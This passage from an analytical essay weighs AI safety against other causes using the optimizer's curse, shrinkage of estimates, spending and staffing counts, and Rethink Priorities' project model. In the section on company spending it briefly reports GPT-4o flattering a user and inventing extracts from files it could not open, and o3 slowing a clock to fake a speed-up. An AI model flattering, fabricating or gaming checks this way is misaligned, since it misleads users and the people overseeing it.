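Picking the highest of several estimates adds to the problem, an effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each with an error of one unit. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will be 0.85 too high on average. With 30 options the figure is about 2, as Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) explains. If the error is two powers of ten, as in the example above, an analyst choosing among just three options will overestimate the winner about fiftyfold.

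The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) fixed a mistake in their simulation. When the true values are one unit apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 (they had first published 0.22), and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the expected disappointment is 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

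Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that a person relying on an inflated estimate may still be choosing as well as possible and only expecting too much from the result. If every estimate is equally noisy and all the options share a prior, they all have the same weight w, so shrinkage pulls the scores closer together without changing their order.

Uneven noise can change the order, as it does for the medians in the example. Denrell and Liu (2012) model a more extreme case, in which exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit. *A normative theory of luck* explains that the most successful people often owe their results to settings where early luck compounds and outweighs merit.

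A higher estimate can also imply a lower true score when nobody knows how noisy each estimate is. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and an analyst's error spread is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. An estimate of 1.5 probably has the smaller error spread, so the expected true score is about 0.8. An estimate of 4 almost certainly has the larger one, so the expected true score is only about 0.2. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that comparisons between AI safety and cash transfers might work this way. If each estimate's error spread is known, a higher estimate always raises a cause's own updated score, although a rival with a lower but more reliable estimate can still overtake it.

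### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply rough guesses and give to the cause with the highest product. Some of them argued that any imaginable chance of success was enough to make preventing human extinction the best cause.

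One of Karnofsky's examples was a beer-rating site that treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews, at 3.66 stars each. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. This is a form of shrinkage in which the number of reviews serves as the measure of reliability. Karnofsky admitted that he saw no formal reason for choosing ten average reviews instead of one or a hundred, and that the rankings had changed dramatically when the site changed the number.

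For charity he assumed a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this time on the value itself and not its logarithm. He then considered an estimate of X whose error is also X. The formula gives it a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + X²), so the updated value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which peaks when X is 1 and falls as X grows further. An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001.

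Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. A donor who thinks there is a 0.01% chance that the threat is real must pay if the number of victims is large enough, but can refuse under Karnofsky's prior.

Better evidence reduces the shrinkage. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, which Karnofsky wrote later that year, considers several independent, equally rough estimates that all equal X. With K estimates, the updated value is KX ÷ (X² + K), which is at most half the square root of K. That limit is 0.5 for one estimate and 5 for a hundred. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor should look at a charity from many unrelated angles instead of refining one calculation.

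His argument is compatible with maximising expected value. Ord, commenting on the first post, agreed that estimates need adjusting but said the argument was really against using unadjusted numbers. Ord disagreed about the prior, and thought the normal and log-normal distributions were both wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging.

### Kaas's reply on behalf of existential risk charity

The most detailed response is Kaas's *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, paid for the paper and had an interest in its result. Kaas accepted the mathematics of shrinkage but argued that Karnofsky's conclusion needed an extreme prior. In a standard normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. With a prior like that, hardly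 any evidence could establish that a charity was exceptional.

Such exceptions exist. Carl Shulman, in a comment on GiveWell's second post, pointed out that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones. Someone with a normal prior could never believe this, even in hindsight, or believe that the smallpox vaccine or the Green Revolution had done far more good than an average project.

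Shulman also argued that a prior ruling out hugely cost-effective charities implies that humanity will not have a long future. Tracking dangerous asteroids cost little and protects everyone who might live in the future, so it must have been hugely cost-effective if humanity has a long future. It seems wrong to draw a conclusion about humanity's future from an armchair assumption about charities.

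Karnofsky replied that a log-normal prior would avoid the first problem and that his conclusions would still hold. But a log-normal prior brings back the extra term for the mean, which put AI ahead in the example above. Kaas credited Guy Srinivasan with noticing this.

Kaas and Karnofsky agreed that the prior's tail matters most. Suppose one charity claims ten times as much impact as another. If true impacts of the larger size are less than a tenth as common, the bigger claim starts with a lower expected value and needs better evidence to match the smaller one. If they are more than a tenth as common, the tail falls slowly enough that bigger claims have higher expected value even without evidence, which leads to Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky took this as a reason to reject slowly falling tails. Kaas replied that a probability should come from a model of the world, not from a wish to avoid odd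 decisions.

Kaas also showed that existential risk charities could still compete under a fast-falling tail. In his example, the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is (10 ÷ X) to the power of 1.5. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. If a global health charity claims the smaller figure and an existential risk charity claims the larger, the second claim is 100 times as big but 1,000 times less likely before considering the evidence, so it needs evidence ten times as strong to break even. He argued that this is achievable, because most of the million charities are obviously not trying to do the most good and a donor can ignore them.

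Kaas's numbers for AI are much weaker. He treated AI work as a bet that either achieves an estimated benefit or achieves nothing. He took the estimate from a talk by Anna Salamon, who thought a dollar of research on AI risk would save eight present lives. If aid saves a life for $1,000, AI would come out ahead even if Salamon's estimate had only slightly more than a one in 10,000 chance of being right. But at eight lives per dollar, $1 billion would save 8 billion people, which amounts to removing 10,000 basis points of extinction risk, or 100 percentage points. No programme can remove more risk than there is, so the rate could hold only for the first small sums spent.

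Kaas thought the estimate could fall by a few powers of ten without changing his conclusion. At one basis point per $1 billion, the estimate would need about a 42% chance of being right to match the best global health charities. Anyone who doesn't count future generations therefore has much less room for error than Kaas suggested.

A more lasting objection is that shrinking the estimate may count the same doubt twice. The formula assumes that the estimate contains no prior information, but people who estimate the risk from AI have usually considered how often predictions of doom come true. If they have already adjusted their estimates for this, a donor should adjust only for the difference between the donor's prior and the forecaster's.

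In the comments, Karnofsky said he had always agreed with the title of Kaas's essay. He was objecting to a charity whose only argument was that a tiny chance of success would be worth a great deal. He also complained that such calculations tend to leave out the indirect effects of ordinary good work on the distant future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging", replied that he too rejected the mugger's argument and that work on existential risk shouldn't rest on tiny probabilities.

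### Where a prior could come from

Chris Smith, who had been the lead analyst on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness models, doubted that anyone could choose the prior well. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), he argues that shrinkage works for organisations with long records of both their predictions and the measured results. Those records don't exist for most philanthropy, and certainly not for new causes.

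Technology companies are closer to the favourable case. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta. Nobody can run a similar check on methods for estimating extinction risk.

Chris Smith also rejected Karnofsky's solution of letting intuition supply the prior. He argued that Karnofsky could do the calculation if he could describe his prior, and saw no reason to call the process Bayesian if he couldn't. To show how weak such numbers are, Chris Smith said that if asked for the chance that someone would create a working computer copy of a human brain in his lifetime, he might say one in 10,000, then one in 100, and then compromise on one in 1,000.

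Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the optimizer's curse applies whenever people choose an option because it looks good by some uncertain test, even if they use no explicit numbers. Counting how many different models favour an option is one such test. GiveWell staff said they had looked for a general adjustment and found nothing promising. So Chris Smith's objection leaves donors without a reliable correction, but it doesn't justify using the uncorrected numbers.

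The spread of the prior has a large effect even within global health. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's first post, took an estimate that a certain treatment saves a life for $100 and assumed that this described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the cost-effectiveness of 95% of charities fell within a factor of ten (a spread of 0.25), or for $4,500 if the range were a factor of 10,000 (a spread of 1).

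Ord's data on health treatments offer a rough check on the spread. The sixtyfold gap between the best treatment and the median is 1.8 powers of ten. In a set of about a hundred, the best is usually around 2.5 standard deviations above the middle, so one standard deviation would be about 0.7 powers of ten. In the invented example, a spread of 0.7 is just low enough for global health to rank first on both measures. But Ord's data cover treatments within one field, and whole causes probably differ more, as the hundredfold gap that 80,000 Hours sees between global health and US social issues suggests. A spread of 1 or more across causes is therefore plausible, in which case AI would rank first on the mean.

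### A simulation that puts the error at 50,000 times

In June 2026 a blogger posted a simulation on the Effective Altruism Forum which suggested that the optimizer's curse could make the top-ranked existential risk look more than 50,000 times as likely as it is. It works in four steps:

1. The program draws the true probabilities of 100 imaginary threats from a power law, a distribution in which large values are rare. The lowest possible risk is one in ten million, and a risk ten times as high is ten times less common.
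2. It multiplies each probability by a random error. About 68% of the errors are within a factor of 100 in either direction.
3. It picks the threat with the highest estimate and compares that estimate with the truth.
4. It repeats the process several thousand times.

In the median run, the estimate was about 60,000 times too high. In one example, the top threat seemed to have a 6.64% chance of destroying humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002%.

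The blogger chose the power law because earthquakes, wars, terrorist attacks and many other dangers roughly follow one. The size of the errors was based on how widely experts disagree. The result depended heavily on the model's settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, the typical overestimate was about 1,000 times. Each extra power of ten in the error multiplied the overestimate by about 100. Under the most extreme combinations of settings, the results ranged from an underestimate to a trillionfold overestimate.

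In a second version, which bears more directly on AI, half of the threat estimates had errors of one power of ten, and the other half, for threats the blogger called speculative, had errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was really only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's estimate for AI is about 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. The blogger said that someone with Ord's numbers who thought the AI estimate was much less certain could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the bigger threat.

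The blogger says that published estimates are probably too high, perhaps by a great deal, and that an early mistake about AI could have spread through a close-knit community. The blogger does not claim to have measured the error in any actual estimate for AI. The post also calls it crazy to put all one's effort into a single existential risk, but still supports work to prevent such disasters.

The power law assumed for the true risks largely determines the result. Under it, only one threat in 100,000 has a true risk of 1% or more, so the chance that at least one of 100 threats is that dangerous is about one in 1,000. The simulation therefore almost rules out a serious risk from AI before considering any evidence. True risks in the model also have a spread of only about 0.4 powers of ten, while the estimates have an error of 2 powers of ten, so shrinkage discards nearly all the information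 in the estimates.

The factor of 50,000 is also a median. With the same settings, a threat estimated at 5% has a median true risk of about 0.00004%, but the mean is about 0.0023%, nearly 60 times higher. An expected-value ranking uses the mean, so the relevant overestimate is closer to 2,000 times, which would still put AI behind global health.

Several readers disputed the model's assumptions. One said the result followed from making the true risks too similar and the errors too large. The blogger reran the model with more varied risks and smaller errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold. Another reader argued that thinkers with different backgrounds had examined the arguments about AI and reached similar worries, and that growing evidence about AI systems had since made a catastrophe more plausible. A random draw from a list of threats leaves out this kind of evidence.

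A third reader noticed that choosing the threat with the highest estimate is still the best strategy in the basic version, where all errors are equally large. The ranking of existential risks changes only if some estimates are noisier than others. In either version, lowering the estimates for every existential risk would improve global health's standing relative to them, since global health is not an existential risk.

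### Rival causes and shared errors

Like the switch to medians, shrinkage has to apply to every cause. The table below adds two more causes to the example, again with invented inputs and a prior spread of 1. Pandemics start at half of AI's value but with a smaller error, because there is some historical evidence about disease. Factory farming starts at the same value as global health but with a much larger error, mainly because the moral weight of animals is very uncertain.

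| Cause | Estimate | Error | Updated median | Updated mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.52 |
| Pandemics | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.63 |
| Factory farming | 1 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| Global health | 1 | 0.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |

*Estimates, medians and means are logarithms to base 10.*

AI stays ahead of factory farming on both measures and ahead of global health on the mean. Pandemics overtake AI on both measures, by a factor of less than two. When two causes start this close, a modest difference in the reliability of their estimates can change which ranks first.

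These calculations assume the errors are independent, which is doubtful for AI and pandemics. Both estimates depend on guesses about how many people might live in the future and how much of that future a catastrophe would destroy. An error in either guess moves both estimates in the same direction and barely changes the gap between them. Suppose each estimate has an error of 2. If the errors are independent, the gap has an error of about 2.8, but if their correlation is 0.9, the gap's error falls to about 0.9. Shared errors therefore weaken the case for shrinking AI's lead over other existential risks. They do much less to weaken the case for shrinking its lead over global health, whose estimates don't depend on the same guesses.

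Errors that forecasters share have the opposite effect, because they make agreement about AI less informative. If ten people estimate AI's score with independent errors of 2, their average has an error of about 0.6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the forecasters read the same books and belong to the same community, the average has an error of about 1.5, and adding forecasters could not bring it below 1.4. With independent errors, an average estimate of 3 would put AI well ahead of global health on both the mean and the median. With correlated errors, AI would still lead on the mean, but the medians would be almost equal.

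## Spending and staffing records: is AI safety still neglected?

Neglectedness depends on how much money and how many people are already devoted to a problem. That looks easier to check than the possible error in an estimate, which shrinkage depends on and nobody can observe. Spending on AI safety has grown quickly, and the usual totals leave out most of what AI companies spend on it. The third correction adds this missing spending.

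### Why existing spending lowers the value of the next dollar

The first people to work on a problem can usually take the best opportunities, which leaves harder ones for those who come later. The ITN formula turns this into a rule by assuming logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If a doubling solves a share d and present spending is R, the share that one more dollar solves is

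> d ÷ (0.69 × R)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose each doubling solves 5% of a problem. When the world spends $100 million a year, another $1 million solves about 0.07% of it. When the world spends $1 billion, the same $1 million solves about 0.007%. The drop is tenfold whatever the value of d.

### What philanthropists give

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed as much as in all of 2025.

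The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) covers the other main funders too.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M | Statement by its staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants so far and overall plans |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Stated plan |
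| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of a stated range |
| Six smaller funders | About $29M | About $50M | Mixed, with two missing |
| **Total** | **About $0.55B** | **About $1.8B** | |

These totals are rough, partly because funders give to each other and some money appears twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving adds up public grants, and the funder's own figure would lower that year's total to about $0.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so some of its $250 million has little to do with AI escaping human control. The bulletin also counts all the money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%.

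Grantees also take time to spend their grants. Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and over $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Spending in 2026 will therefore be lower than $1.8 billion, and spending in the next two years will be higher than new grants alone would suggest.

Much more money may become available. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion a year to all causes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a possible "funding shock" and models how much of such money could reach AI safety after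 donors sell their shares and divide the proceeds among causes.

### Staff in governments and companies

The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Its author searched for relevant organisations, looked at their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

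The list includes Apart Research twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on relevant topics. Another reader still expected the true total to be higher than the list's, because many academics work on AI safety without belonging to an organisation that uses the label.

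80,000 Hours gives a much higher upper limit of 10,000 people working to reduce risks from AI. Its guide puts the number working on alignment and control (making AI do what people intend and containing it if it doesn't) at only about 1,000. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, co-founder Benjamin Todd adds that only tens of people focus directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. If a donor counts 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the neglectedness score falls tenfold with no change in funding.

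Government institutes account for little of the total. The field growth analysis lists about 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, told Ben Smith that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

The same analysis gives guesses for safety staff at four AI companies: 40 at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 110 in all. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at Elon Musk's xAI.

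Safety staff at the big companies could earn millions of dollars a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If 300 people cost $2 million each in pay and computing, company safety teams spend about $0.6 billion a year. Adding $0.1 billion for government institutes and $1.8 billion in grants brings the total for 2026 to about $2.5 billion. The company and government amounts are guesses, but doubling both would raise the total by less than a third.

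### What the rival causes receive

80,000 Hours says work to prevent engineered pandemics receives $1–2 billion a year, or 1/500th of what climate change receives. The fraction doesn't quite match Todd's figure of $1.6 trillion for climate finance, 1/500th of which is $3.2 billion. Todd puts philanthropic funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion. The total could be closer to this or to the $10 billion ceiling given earlier, depending on how much ordinary public health work one includes.

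The part of this money that most resembles AI safety grants is much smaller. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025, and over $150 million in 2026 by the time it published these figures. Its AI grants were more than five times as large in both 2024 and 2025. Pandemics may therefore be more neglected than AI if a donor counts only grants aimed at the worst outcomes.

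Todd says the $400 million a year spent on ending factory farming is 0.03% of US philanthropy. Americans give roughly $600 billion a year, so 0.03% would be about $180 million. Either the percentage is too low or the sum is too high, by a factor of about two. The $400 million covers only philanthropy, so it excludes companies' investment in meat substitutes and public money such as the £27 million that the Good Food Institute, a non-profit, helped to secure from the British government.

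On grants alone, AI safety received slightly more than farmed animals in 2025 and about 4.5 times as much in 2026.

### Which company spending counts

80,000 Hours used to count resources that might help with a problem even if nobody intended them to. It found this impractical and now counts only resources that people allocate to solve the problem. A researcher whom Google DeepMind hired to look for signs of deception inside AI models would count, but not an engineer who stops a chatbot from inventing legal cases so that law firms will buy it.

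A whole company's spending is hard to classify by intention. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Taken literally, that could make all of its research and development count as safety work. R&D World puts this spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, in which alignment is mostly an ordinary engineering problem. On that reading, most of the money pays for the technology that creates the risk.

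A more useful test for a donor is whether company work replaces something a grant would have bought. Suppose companies spend K dollars on making products reliable, and each of those dollars does as much to prevent a catastrophe as c dollars of dedicated safety work. Then

> counted spending = dedicated safety spending + c × K

and the dispute is about c.

Full credit (c = 1) makes sense if dangerous AI is an extreme version of faulty AI. Customers and people worried about losing control of AI both want a system that follows instructions, tells the truth and doesn't delete files without permission. Todd notes that many people at AI companies expect ordinary development to resolve these concerns. If they are right, firms have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem and philanthropists have little to add.

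Zero credit makes sense if products can become more appealing without becoming safer. Todd describes how GPT-4o praised a writer's essays and made up extracts from them, although it couldn't open the files. It probably learned to flatter because the people rating its answers during training preferred flattery. Such training rewards behaviour that looks good to the rater, so a system could pass commercial tests while pursuing other aims. Reliable products also bring in revenue, which companies can spend on more powerful models. If they do, the work increases the danger, and the estimated risk should be raised because the amount of useful safety work stays the same.

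The evidence best supports giving companies' work on commercial problems partial credit as safety work. Some of these problems are small versions of the ones that could lead to catastrophe. Todd reports that when OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster, it slowed the computer's clock so that the program only seemed faster. Customers want such cheating stopped, and methods that stop it may help with more capable systems. But a company can stop working on the problem once customers are satisfied, whereas preventing a catastrophe requires methods that still work when an AI system can tell a test from real use.

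Even dedicated safety teams may deserve less than full credit. The expert panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index gave no company a grade above D+ for existential safety. Some panelists doubted the value of examining a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it.

The credit, c, also depends on the type of AI risk. Making AI obedient does nothing to stop its owners from using it to seize power, and might help them. For that risk, c is zero or negative, and the field remains tiny however much companies spend on reliability.

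### The score after a recount

Suppose that AI companies together spend $10 billion a year on making their products reliable. This figure is invented, and equals about half of Anthropic's annual research and development spending at its early 2026 rate. The table counts three different shares of it as safety spending and adds each to the $2.5 billion of dedicated spending.

The factory farming column starts from the older estimate that AI leads by 100 to 1,000 times, which was based on the two causes being similarly neglected. It keeps spending on farmed animals at $400 million. The global health column starts from a lead of 1 to 100 times, on the assumption that this lead reflected the $0.5 billion in AI grants in 2025.

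| Credit for reliability work | Counted spending | AI compared with factory farming | AI compared with global health |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5B | 16 to 160 times ahead | 5 times behind to 20 times ahead |
| A quarter | $5B | 8 to 80 times ahead | 10 times behind to 10 times ahead |
| Full | $12.5B | 3 to 32 times ahead | 25 times behind to 4 times ahead |

AI stays ahead of factory farming in every row. Growth in dedicated spending alone is enough to put its lead over global health in doubt, without counting any reliability work. If reliability work is counted in full and AI's initial lead was small, AI drops from a practical tie with global health to below it.

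The table is somewhat biased against AI because it counts spending broadly only for AI. A donor who counts work on chatbot reliability as AI safety spending should also count vaccine companies' research as pandemic spending and investment in plant-based meat as spending on farmed animals. If investment in plant-based meat came to $4 billion a year and a quarter of it counted, spending on farmed animals would rise from $0.4 billion to $1.4 billion, and AI's lead would be 3.5 times larger in every row.

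Pandemics are the closest rival to AI, so small differences in how spending is counted matter most in that comparison. If the two were level when AI received $0.5 billion, AI's rise to $2.5 billion would put pandemics up to five times ahead. Counting spending broadly for both would raise the AI total 25-fold and the pandemic total five- to tenfold, leaving pandemics 2.5 to 5 times ahead. AI would then no longer rank first, but the two would still be practically tied. If 80,000 Hours already counted the money committed in 2026 when it judged the two nearly tied, only the reliability work is new and the change is smaller.

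### Whether returns are really logarithmic

Todd has suggested that the world will probably spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the coming decades, and perhaps hundreds of billions. Donations at that point would do perhaps 10 to 100 times less good per dollar than the first billion. That drop is consistent with logarithmic returns if total spending reaches $10 billion to $100 billion. Todd's best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic throughout, with perhaps slightly rising returns up to the first $100 million or 100 people.

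He also gave a rough example for existential risk as a whole. The first percentage point of reduction might cost $10 billion and the next over $100 billion, so the reduction per billion dollars would fall from 10 basis points to less than one. Counting only people alive today, existential risk work breaks even with the best global health charities at about 0.42 basis points per billion dollars. On those guesses, it could do better than global health for the first $10 billion and then come close to losing its advantage.

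Todd's argument concerns total spending over time, while the recount above uses annual spending. The total is the better measure if old research stays useful. Suppose donors had spent $2 billion on AI safety before 2026 and then added $1.8 billion. The total would nearly double and the value of the next dollar would roughly halve, although annual grants more than tripled. But if AI changes so fast that old research soon becomes useless, annual spending is the better measure.

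A common reply is that young fields can have flat or rising returns, because early money builds the capacity to use later money. In 2019, Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The programme's first group had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Later donors can fund these people, who were not available for earlier donors to hire.

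Better AI has also made some safety research easier. Coefficient Giving says that by early 2025 the main limits were money and talent, no longer a shortage of useful research approaches. Its technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. In the formula, easier research counts as higher tractability. If spending triples and the share of the problem solved by each doubling of spending also triples, the next dollar does as much good as before.

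It is unclear how long this can last. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post by Coefficient Giving, says that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years but have too few people to find and check projects. Asked why some good organisations still lacked money, its author said that grantmakers were short of time, and that some organisations could use more money productively but not well enough to meet the funder's standard. The second reason is a sign of diminishing returns.

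New money is also lowering the value of the next dollar in global health, which offsets part of AI's loss. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell lowered its minimum standard for grants from eight times its benchmark to six. Coefficient Giving halved its own standard, from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000. If returns are logarithmic, these are the drops one would expect from a third more money and from a doubling, respectively.

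### How much spending would cancel the lead

If AI's lead over factory farming is 100 to 1,000 times when both receive $400 million a year, then under logarithmic returns the lead would disappear once counted AI spending reached $40 billion to $400 billion a year. The lower figure is about twice Anthropic's annual research and development spending at its early 2026 rate, and about equal to the possible new giving to all causes from AI wealth. Against global health, a hundredfold lead calculated at $0.5 billion of AI spending would disappear at $50 billion, and a tenfold lead at $5 billion.

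The answer depends heavily on how fast returns fall. Suppose the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ Rᵏ, where k is 1 under logarithmic returns and 0 if returns never fall. In the next table, both causes start at $400 million, and spending on farmed animals stays there.

| k | Effect of ten times more spending | Cancels a 100-fold lead | Cancels a 1,000-fold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Value falls 3-fold | $4 trillion | $400 trillion |
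| 1 | Value falls 10-fold | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 1.5 | Value falls 32-fold | $9 billion | $40 billion |
| 2 | Value falls 100-fold | $4 billion | $13 billion |

At $2.5 billion, AI keeps its lead over factory farming in every row. The lead is smaller at $12.5 billion, but it disappears only if reliability work gets full credit and returns also fall faster than logarithmically.

The shortage of grantmakers also means that AI could rank higher for someone choosing a career than for a donor. According to the recruitment post, a new grantmaker would direct an estimated $30 million or more in the first year, and without enough grantmakers such money usually waits another year. While the shortage lasts, an extra donation may do less than the formula implies, and a well-qualified person may do more.

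## Project models: scoring specific safety work instead of the whole cause

Even with an accurate count of spending, an estimate for a whole cause gives only the value of a typical extra dollar. Donors fund particular projects, such as a training programme or a campaign for a new law, and the fourth correction is to score these projects instead.

Even when a problem is huge, there may be no cost-effective project to fund. Money spent on making AI safe achieves nothing if the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time, or so easy that companies will solve it anyway. Donations can help only between these extremes, and only if companies and governments adopt the solutions. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes, gave these reasons for assuming that a programme costing $8 billion or more would have only about a 3% chance of affecting the risk from misaligned AI.

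Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* points out that a cause can score well on scale, tractability and neglectedness while its projects range from highly effective to harmful.

### The quantities in a project model

The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck set out the main quantities in a conference talk for Rethink Priorities. A model needs the chance that a project changes the risk at all (p), the chance that the change is for the better (g), the reduction in risk if it helps (G) and the increase if it backfires (B). Then

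> expected risk removed = p × [g × G − (1 − g) × B]

Dividing a project's expected reduction in risk by its cost gives basis points per billion dollars. Suppose a $1 billion project has a 20% chance of having any effect, and that effect would either lower or raise the risk by 10 basis points. If the effect has a 70% chance of being good, the project lowers the risk by 0.2 × (7 − 3) = 0.8 basis points on average. At 55%, the average reduction is 0.2 basis points, and below 50%, the project raises the risk on average. Ignoring the chance of harm would give a reduction of 1.4 basis points in the first case.

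A project's value also depends on how long its effect lasts. A safety law that is repealed after five years is worth much less than one that lowers the risk for a century.

Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, cites surveys in which researchers typically say that an effective project removes 0.1 to 10 basis points of risk per billion dollars, or between $12,500 and $125 per present life saved. She adds that the chance of backfire matters most for projects at the lower end, whose small benefits are easily outweighed. A project that might remove a great deal of risk can still be worthwhile even with a fair chance of doing harm.

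### The 2023 cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause cost-effectiveness model applies this approach to global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It uses the Monte Carlo method, which means simulating an uncertain process many times with random inputs and averaging the results. For an existential risk project, each run works roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a value for every uncertain input, including the project's cost, the size of its effect and the yearly risk of extinction in successive eras.
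2. It draws at random whether the project has any effect, and whether that effect is good or bad.
3. It draws whether a catastrophe happens, and whether the project prevented or caused it.
4. It counts the years of human life gained or lost. By default it stops after 1,000 years and limits the population to what Earth can support.

The program does this 150,000 times and reports the average in DALYs averted per $1,000. For global health, it mostly takes existing estimates from GiveWell and others and adds uncertainty ranges. For animals, it multiplies the number affected by the improvement in their welfare, then adjusts for the chance that they are conscious and for how intensely they can feel.

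A user who recorded the results under the default settings got these figures:

| Project | DALYs averted per $1,000 | Runs with no effect | Lowest score under risk-averse weightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken welfare campaign | 719 | 19% | 221 |
| Very large programme on misaligned AI | 154 | Over 99.6% | −56 |
| Portfolio of biosecurity projects | 132 | Over 99.9% | 0 |
| Very large programme on nanotechnology safety | 73 | Over 99.9% | −10 |
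| Strong global health programme | 39 | 0% | 31 |
| Carp welfare project | 36 | 69% | 2 |
| GiveWell's minimum standard | 21 | 0% | 16 |
| Cash transfers | 1.7 | 0% | 1 |

In risk-neutral expected value, the chicken campaign scores 4.7 times as high as the AI programme, so AI loses first place, though the two are still practically tied. AI scores seven times as high as GiveWell's minimum standard and only slightly higher than biosecurity.

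The AI programme has a 2.7% chance of changing the risk, and 30% of those changes are harmful. But it has an effect, good or bad, in under 0.4% of the model's runs, because a change in the risk usually doesn't change the outcome.

Rare effects also make the simulated average unstable. As one reader explained, a project might have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. A batch of 150,000 runs would contain one or two successes on average, and more than a fifth of batches would contain none. When Rethink Priorities let the simulated future run for much longer than 1,000 years, the average switched between positive and negative from one batch to the next and stabilized only after billions of runs. If a quarter of a project's effects are harmful, roughly a quarter of batches can have a negative average, because the single largest outcome determines the sign.

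### How far to trust the default inputs

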